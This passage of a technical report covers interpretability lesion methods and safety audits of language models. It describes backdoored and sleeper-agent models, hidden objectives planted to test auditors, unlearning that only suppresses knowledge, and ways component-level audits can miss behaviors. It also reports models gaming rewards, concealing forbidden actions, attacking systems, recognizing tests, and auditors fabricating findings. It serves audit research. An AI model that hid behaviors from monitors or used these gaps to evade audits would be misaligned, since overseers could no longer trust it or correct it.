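| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
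| None | 1,565 | 45% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two binary digits, and none of them is specialized for a game. A researcher who didn't know the design might still call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" and others "Space Invaders transistors". The chip shows a double dissociation, because one lesion stops only Donkey Kong and another stops only Space Invaders.

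Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts before drawing its first image. A fault in a transistor needed for subtraction will then stop only Donkey Kong. If the researchers add a fourth game that also subtracts early on, the same fault will stop both games, and the name "Donkey Kong transistor" will no longer fit, even though the transistor's job has not changed. The third step of the double dissociation argument still holds, since each game depended on an operation that the other did not need. The mistake is to name the part after the task used to find it, as researchers did when they named the negative name mover heads after the name task.

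The 1,560 transistors whose failure stopped every game include parts that any program needs, so these failures don't help explain any particular game. The 1,565 whose failure had no effect aren't necessarily useless. Some may matter only later in a game, and others may do no harm when stuck on but would stop the game if stuck off. Jonas and Kording tested only transistors stuck on, and the choice of replacement value affects the result here, as it does in a language model.

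The paper's other analyses often looked convincing but explained little. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as neurons in visual areas respond to features of an image. But the five shown in the paper had no direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but they were byproducts of the computation. A standard test of whether one region's past activity helps predict another's correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, where the chip builds up results. When the chip ran Pitfall, however, the test missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

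They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which closely followed the chip's clock or the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip carries out a program. Computer science students learn that from a diagram of instructions, registers and adders.

### Objections to the chip experiment

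Jonas and Kording accept the objection that a brain is not a processor, and they advise caution about generalizing from one to the other. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors, and change with experience. But most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, so if a method fails on the chip, there is reason to doubt that it will succeed on a brain.

The comparison is also less fair because the 6502 is a general-purpose processor. The differences between Donkey Kong and Pitfall come from the program in the game cartridge, which the researchers did not damage, so there was no reason to expect a part of the chip to be specific to Donkey Kong. A brain or a neural network stores much of what it has learned in its own connections, so it could have a part specialized for faces or verbs. The experiment shows that a lesion can suggest a specialization that doesn't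 exist, but not how often this happens in systems that do have specialized parts.

Larger lesions might also have given better results. A few years earlier, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* described an imaginary neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with a faulty display all have damage to the video card. This finding is correct and would help someone repair a computer, but it doesn't explain how the video card works. Jonas and Kording agree that destroying the whole graphics chip might reveal its general function, but they consider locating a function only the beginning of understanding it.

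They also suggest better experiments. If the processor had repeated one arithmetic operation, a lesion would have revealed more about the parts involved. Someone who already knew that processors contain adders, and who could control the inputs to one part of the chip, might have found the adder. Feucht and colleagues did something similar in Llama when they replaced the inputs to one MLP layer and traced addition to 28 neurons.

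In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Kording point out that a person can specify a network that learns to recognize objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but training gives it millions of weights that have no comparably short description. They suggest that brains may be similar, and that the rules by which brains develop and learn may be easier to understand than the finished wiring. If so, a part's role may have no simple description even when researchers can locate the part perfectly.

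### Brains, chips and transformers

A neural network gives researchers nearly the same access as the simulated chip. They can record every neuron, change any value exactly, restore it, and repeat the experiment on an identical copy. Brain lesion studies can't be repeated this way because no two brains or lesions are identical. Language model researchers can also remove a component while holding the others at their original values, which is impossible in a living brain. This enforces the locality assumption, that removing one component leaves the others unchanged, and researchers use it to measure direct effects. Without this technique, the assumption fails in almost every transformer, because removing any component changes the divisor that normalization applies to all the others.

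An animal that loses part of its brain keeps learning, and the remaining areas adjust over days or months. A language model's weights stay fixed during an ordinary ablation, so any compensation happens within a single run. Ablation is therefore more like suddenly silencing a region of a bird's brain than permanently damaging it. It may likewise overstate a component's role, because it gives later layers inputs that never occurred in training.

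Experiments that let a model continue training are more like permanent damage followed by recovery. When Li and colleagues held some of a model's attention patterns fixed, the harm was much smaller if the model still had time to adapt.

Dong and colleagues' models also show a double dissociation. Freezing the MLPs impaired memorization but not retrieval, and making attention ignore the input did the most harm to retrieval. In a patient, this pattern would suggest that separate brain areas did the two tasks before the injury. But these models were never intact, so the fourth step of the usual argument doesn't apply to them.

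The word "part" means something different in a brain than in a transformer. A brain area occupies one place, has its own inputs, and contains many types of cell. Attention heads and MLPs are types of component that engineers chose and repeated in every layer, so they resemble types of cell more than brain areas. Saying that a model stores facts in its MLPs is like saying that a brain stores memories in a certain type of neuron, wherever such neurons occur. A claim about the MLP in layer 6 is more like a claim about Broca's area. Evidence for a claim about MLPs in general doesn't support a claim about the MLP in one layer, and tracing a fact to one layer has proved a poor guide to which layer to edit to change that fact.

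A component's type limits what it can do more strictly in a transformer than anatomy does in the brain. Only attention heads can move information between positions, so any behavior that requires this must involve them, regardless of what an ablation shows. The microprocessor has only one type of transistor, so knowing a transistor's type doesn't help determine whether it belongs to an adder or a register.

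Neuroscientists often assume that a neuron that responds much more strongly to one thing than to others is important for processing that thing. Ari Morcos and colleagues tested this assumption in image networks in 2018 and found that units that responded much more strongly to one category mattered no more to overall accuracy than other units. Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. When they removed single units, overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on particular categories could fall sharply. As with the processor and its games, whether a part seemed to matter depended on which behaviors the researchers tested.

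Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems that are already understood before trusting them on brains. Boglioni and colleagues did this for language models by confining invented facts to chosen weights. A method that fails such a test probably won't work on an ordinary model either, though one that passes may still fail there.

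## Safety audits that look at one kind of component

A safety audit examines a model for dangerous or hidden behavior before or during its use. An auditor can test what the model writes and, with access to the weights, also study its components. The auditor may want to detect a behavior, find its cause, confirm that a repair worked, or support a claim that the behavior is absent, and each of these aims requires stronger evidence than the one before it.

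| Aim | What the auditor has to show | What can go wrong if the audit covers one component type |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a behavior | A signal in the model accompanies the behavior | Other components may sometimes produce the behavior without the signal |
| Find its cause | Changing a component changes the behavior, and by how much | The component may only pass on what another one computed |
| Confirm a repair | The behavior stays away on new inputs, and the rest of the model still works | Other components may still be able to produce the behavior |
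| Support a claim of absence | The search would have found the behavior wherever it arose | The behavior may arise in components outside the search |

The redundant toy network in the first section, which outputs the larger of two equal signals, shows why the requirements grow. An auditor can detect a high output from either signal, but must know about both to explain it and change both to lower it. An auditor who finds both signals low can rule out a high output only if they also know that the network has no third signal.

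### Neurons as audit tools

In a second study from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether MLP neurons could be used to audit open-weight models. Unlike probes and SAEs, neurons need no extra training, but someone has to pick the relevant ones. Shone and Dunlap did this with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and the words the J-lens finds in the neuron's output vector.

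The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the models about as well as trained methods. So neurons are probably most useful for harms that nobody has collected examples of. As with the toxic vectors in GPT-2 Medium, the steering result doesn't show that these neurons normally cause the behavior.

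Shone and Dunlap then compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Researchers had deliberately trained the finetuned models to misbehave. Some had backdoors, behaviors that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave more widely, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Finetuning appeared to reuse neurons whose roles pretraining had already fixed, so a description of a neuron in the base model could help explain what had changed.

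They also ran a blind test on 68 adapters, small sets of weight changes that alter a model's behavior. According to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (iFeng), 58 of the adapters produced a hidden behavior, such as stating an implanted falsehood or assuming the user's gender, and ten were clean controls. The auditor was an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, which didn't know what each adapter did. It audited each of the 58 adapters with hidden behaviors three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set.

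| Tools | Audits that identified the hidden behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and pushing the model further in the directions that finetuning had changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, and neuron readings | 75% |

One model brought up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behavior never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three attempts.

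The percentages cover only models that had something to find, so they don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag a clean model. The test was also well suited to comparing a model with its base, because each adapter had a narrow purpose and many of the changed neurons were probably relevant to it. In a comparison between a new flagship model and its base, one bad change would be harder to notice among the effects of a great deal of training, nearly all of it intended.

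### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Unlearning is a kind of repair, so an auditor may have to confirm that it worked. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The usual test is WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A model that knows nothing should score about 25%, and some of the 23 came close.

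In the usual test, the model answers with a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer. 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A model can sometimes guess an answer from its wording, so this result alone doesn't prove that the knowledge survived. Better evidence is that, in several of the models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place.

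The unlearning methods lowered scores in two main ways. Some, including all those that looked successful on the usual test, created something like a backdoor, in which cybersecurity text disrupts the model's computation. Four others (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) seemed to let the answer form in earlier layers and then suppress it close to the output. In those models, neurons that are active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active as before, or hundreds of times for TAR.

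Some of the evidence came from shifts in activations rather than from individual neurons. In models trained with two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in one overall direction. When the researchers removed only that direction, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 without looking inside the models. They finetuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other forgotten facts that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Their test shows that the knowledge is recoverable, and the neuron study helps explain what was blocking it.

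Altering neurons to remove a fact can also make the model give a false answer in its place. iFeng describes an example from the companion study, in which 15 of 18 test facts disappeared only after changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. When the researchers altered the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. This change would pass a test that checked only whether the right answer was gone.

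### What a search of neurons could miss

A developer can finetune a model by changing only its attention matrices. The neurons' weights then stay the same, though their activations may change because they receive different information from attention. Comparing activations might reveal that something changed, but it would point to neurons affected by the change rather than to its source.

Safety training may depend heavily on attention. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (2025) found that the parts models need to resist harmful requests make up less than 1% of all parameters and lie mostly in the attention layers. (It uses "neuron" more broadly than this report, to include parts of attention layers.) The parts needed for safety also differed between languages, so an audit in English may not cover the safeguards for other languages. Chen, Wang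 and colleagues trained only the MLP layers, so an auditor who relied only on their study would have had no reason to inspect attention.

A search that covers every MLP neuron can still miss some of them. Confidence neurons favor almost no tokens, so translating their output vectors into words would reveal little about what they do. Ranking neurons by how much they changed would also work poorly for finding the many tiny shifts that DPO makes.

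### Reading the residual stream

An auditor can avoid choosing a component type by reading the residual stream, which sums the outputs of all types. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for turning this sum into text. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a residual stream vector $h$ in place of a token's embedding and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors, and the researchers measure success as

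$$\text{fraction of variance explained}=1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output and $\bar h$ is the average vector. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions omitted or distorted a substantial part of each vector.

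This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. The researchers kept them readable by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text and by penalizing the verbalizer if its writing changed too much. But the descriptions contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which hardly changed during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighboring tokens are more likely to be true.

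The method helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne". Similar references appeared in conversations that ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. They traced the behavior to its origin in training without identifying which heads or neurons were involved.

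Another case did need a method that follows the computation. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers inferred that the model had registered the conflict rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported this account by showing that the model drew on both numbers but attended more strongly to the one it had calculated. A graph that holds attention fixed can show this difference but can't explain it.

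A description can't identify the responsible component because the residual stream contains only the sum of what the components write. If the attention heads write (2, 0) and the MLP layers write (0, 1), the stream contains (2, 1). It would contain the same vector if the heads wrote (0, 1) and the MLP layers wrote (2, 0), so the verbalizer would receive the same input. The verbalizer also reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, so it can't describe what later components add.

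The residual stream can still reveal whether the model recognizes a test, which affects nearly every other part of an audit. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It didn't, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion, but the descriptions of its residual stream referred to a constructed scenario and a safety evaluation. Good behavior in a test the model recognizes is weaker evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

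Nobody can check these descriptions against what the model "really" believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they changed as expected. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the description of any sampled token did. Signs of awareness were more common in evaluations than in real use and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real programming work, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

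### Exercises with planted behaviors

Nobody knows in advance what an audit of a real model should find, so researchers plant behaviors in models and see whether auditors can find them. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the reward models that score AI outputs during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

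Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to AI auditors. Those with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause more often than auditors with other tools, and they could succeed without the training data, which outside auditors may not be allowed to see. Their success shows that the hidden objective was readable in the residual stream, but it doesn't show that they had found the components responsible for it.

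Testing a method on a single planted objective gives little evidence of how well it works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 types of hidden behavior, such as opposing AI regulation or flattering users, and trained them not to admit the behavior when asked directly. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Auditors did much better on models that learned the behavior from synthetic documents than on models that learned it from demonstrations. An auditor's success rate is therefore specific to the tools and planted behaviors tested, and it may not apply to behavior that arises in some other way.

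This may help explain why neuron readings were so useful to Shone and Dunlap's auditor, which could compare each model with its base. It also shows that if varied prompts reliably reveal a behavior, an auditor who only wants to detect it has little reason to examine components.

Audit exercises also have to include clean models, which have no hidden behavior to find. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained AI auditors on models whose system prompts contained a hidden behavior. When they rewarded an auditor for how alarming its findings were, or for naming the planted behavior, it learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, but they also had to include clean models to keep false accusations rare.

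With half of the training devoted to such models, an auditor based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. The Haiku auditor scored 99.6 on a separate measure of avoiding false accusations. It usually varied one aspect of a situation at a time and compared the responses, instead of pressing the model to confess.

### Three mistaken conclusions

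An auditor who searches only one kind of component can declare a model safe when another kind produces the harmful behavior. Dong and colleagues' Frozen-MLP model, which learned retrieval while its MLP weights stayed frozen, is an extreme example. An auditor who compared only those weights before and after training would find no difference and might conclude that the model had learned nothing.

How reassuring a clean result should be depends on what the search could have found. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and an audit method finds 75% of such behaviors and never accuses a clean model. If the method finds nothing, the remaining chance is

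$$\frac{0.10\times 0.25}{0.10\times 0.25+0.90}\approx 2.7\%.$$

If half of the possible behaviors arise in components the method doesn't examine, the method would find only 37.5% of them overall, and the chance that the behavior is present despite a clean result would be about 6.5%. If the behavior could arise only in the unexamined components, that chance would still be 10%. An auditor who measures the success rate only on behaviors planted in the examined components would calculate 2.7% in every case.

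Another mistake is to repair a real but minor cause. Dampening the toxic neurons in Llama achieved only about 3% of DPO's effect. With enough prompts, even an improvement this small could be statistically significant, so an auditor has to measure how much of the behavior remains, not only whether the repair had an effect. Developers could have made the same mistake with the language switching in Opus 4.6 by suppressing only the signal for Russian. The model could still have switched to Chinese or Arabic, because the faulty training data affected several languages.

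Auditors can also mistake a signal that predicts misbehavior for its cause. Anthropic researchers reported that a simple probe can detect when a "sleeper agent", a model with a backdoor, is about to misbehave. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a probe direction from the same six questions and tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along it. This worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but someone using an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger.

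A probe can succeed on activations that don't drive the output, so Harabor and colleagues' result doesn't make the probe a bad detector. The random directions were an essential control. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, though, and larger models might respond differently. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

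Intervening on a signal can sometimes show that it influences behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that offered a reward for even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but descriptions of its residual stream did mention it. The researchers edited these descriptions to refer to a penalty instead, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector, and applied it at one token in the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. So information about the reward at that token affected the answer, though the experiment doesn't identify which components wrote it there or acted on it.

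### When a detector is enough

An auditor often doesn't need to know what causes a behavior. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which is when an AI agent gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The probes detect a clear signal in models' activations that accompanies this behavior, and they can monitor for it in real time and at large scale. They are useful if they catch enough cheating and raise few enough false alarms, even if the signal is a byproduct rather than a cause.

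Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain cheating. A detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is 999 transcripts. A reviewer who reads all 1,089 flagged transcripts will find 90 cases of cheating, compared with about one in the same number of transcripts chosen at random. The detector is very useful for finding examples, even though more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. But it misses ten cases, so it can't support a claim that a model never cheats.

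The large laboratories have moved toward work of this kind. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems that directly affect safety and on which progress can be measured. They recommend choosing a test task that stands in for the real goal and starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning. They recommend developing more complicated methods only if these fail.

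*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. If he is right, audits of a model's internals may never prove that a dangerous behavior is absent, though they could still detect many that are present.

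A year later, Lindsey (2026) described in *Interpretability team priorities update* how Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its own focus. The team used to concentrate on breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring for misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words, finding the root causes of unwanted behavior, and doing basic research on how models think and generalize.

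Recent models have made safety audits more urgent. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to those decisions, and a detector alone can't show them this. Anthropic's new priorities therefore still require some causal explanation, though not necessarily a full account of every component.

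Critics worry about what this approach will leave unstudied. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that judging research by performance on practical tasks will favor whatever beats simpler methods, even if it adds nothing to understanding. It criticizes natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace a description to a particular part of an activation and because the verbalizer may invent the thoughts that an auditor is trying to monitor. This criticism is less persuasive for detection, where beating a simpler method is a sensible standard and researchers can measure false alarms. It matters more for claims that a behavior is absent, because planting behaviors shows which ones a method finds, but not whether researchers have thought of every kind worth planting.

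### What an audit report should disclose

Outside reviewers already disclose some limits of their work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state at the start of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the review was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. They also disclose that Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but made no redactions. Readers can therefore tell that METR assessed Anthropic's evidence without examining the model itself.

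A report on an audit of a model's internals should name the component types, layers and token positions that the auditors examined, and list the ones they left out. "We examined the model's activations" is too vague, because it could refer to MLP neurons in every layer or to the residual stream at one layer. If the auditors used learned features or written descriptions, the report should give the share of the activations that these failed to reconstruct. It should also describe the prompts, including their languages, and any signs that the model recognized that it was being tested.

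An audit report that makes a causal claim should state what the auditors changed, what they replaced it with, and whether attention patterns and normalization could change in response. It should give the size of the effect alongside the size of the whole behavior, and the result of the same intervention on random components or in random directions. If the auditors claim a repair, the report should also include an attempt to bring the behavior back and describe what the model does instead.

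Auditors who claim that a model lacks a behavior need to have measured how likely their procedure is to detect one. They should report how often the same procedure found planted behaviors, how often it wrongly flagged clean models, and how researchers planted the behaviors. At least some of those behaviors should depend on components that the method doesn't examine directly. For an audit of MLP neurons, researchers could plant a behavior by training only the attention heads and check whether the auditors still find it.
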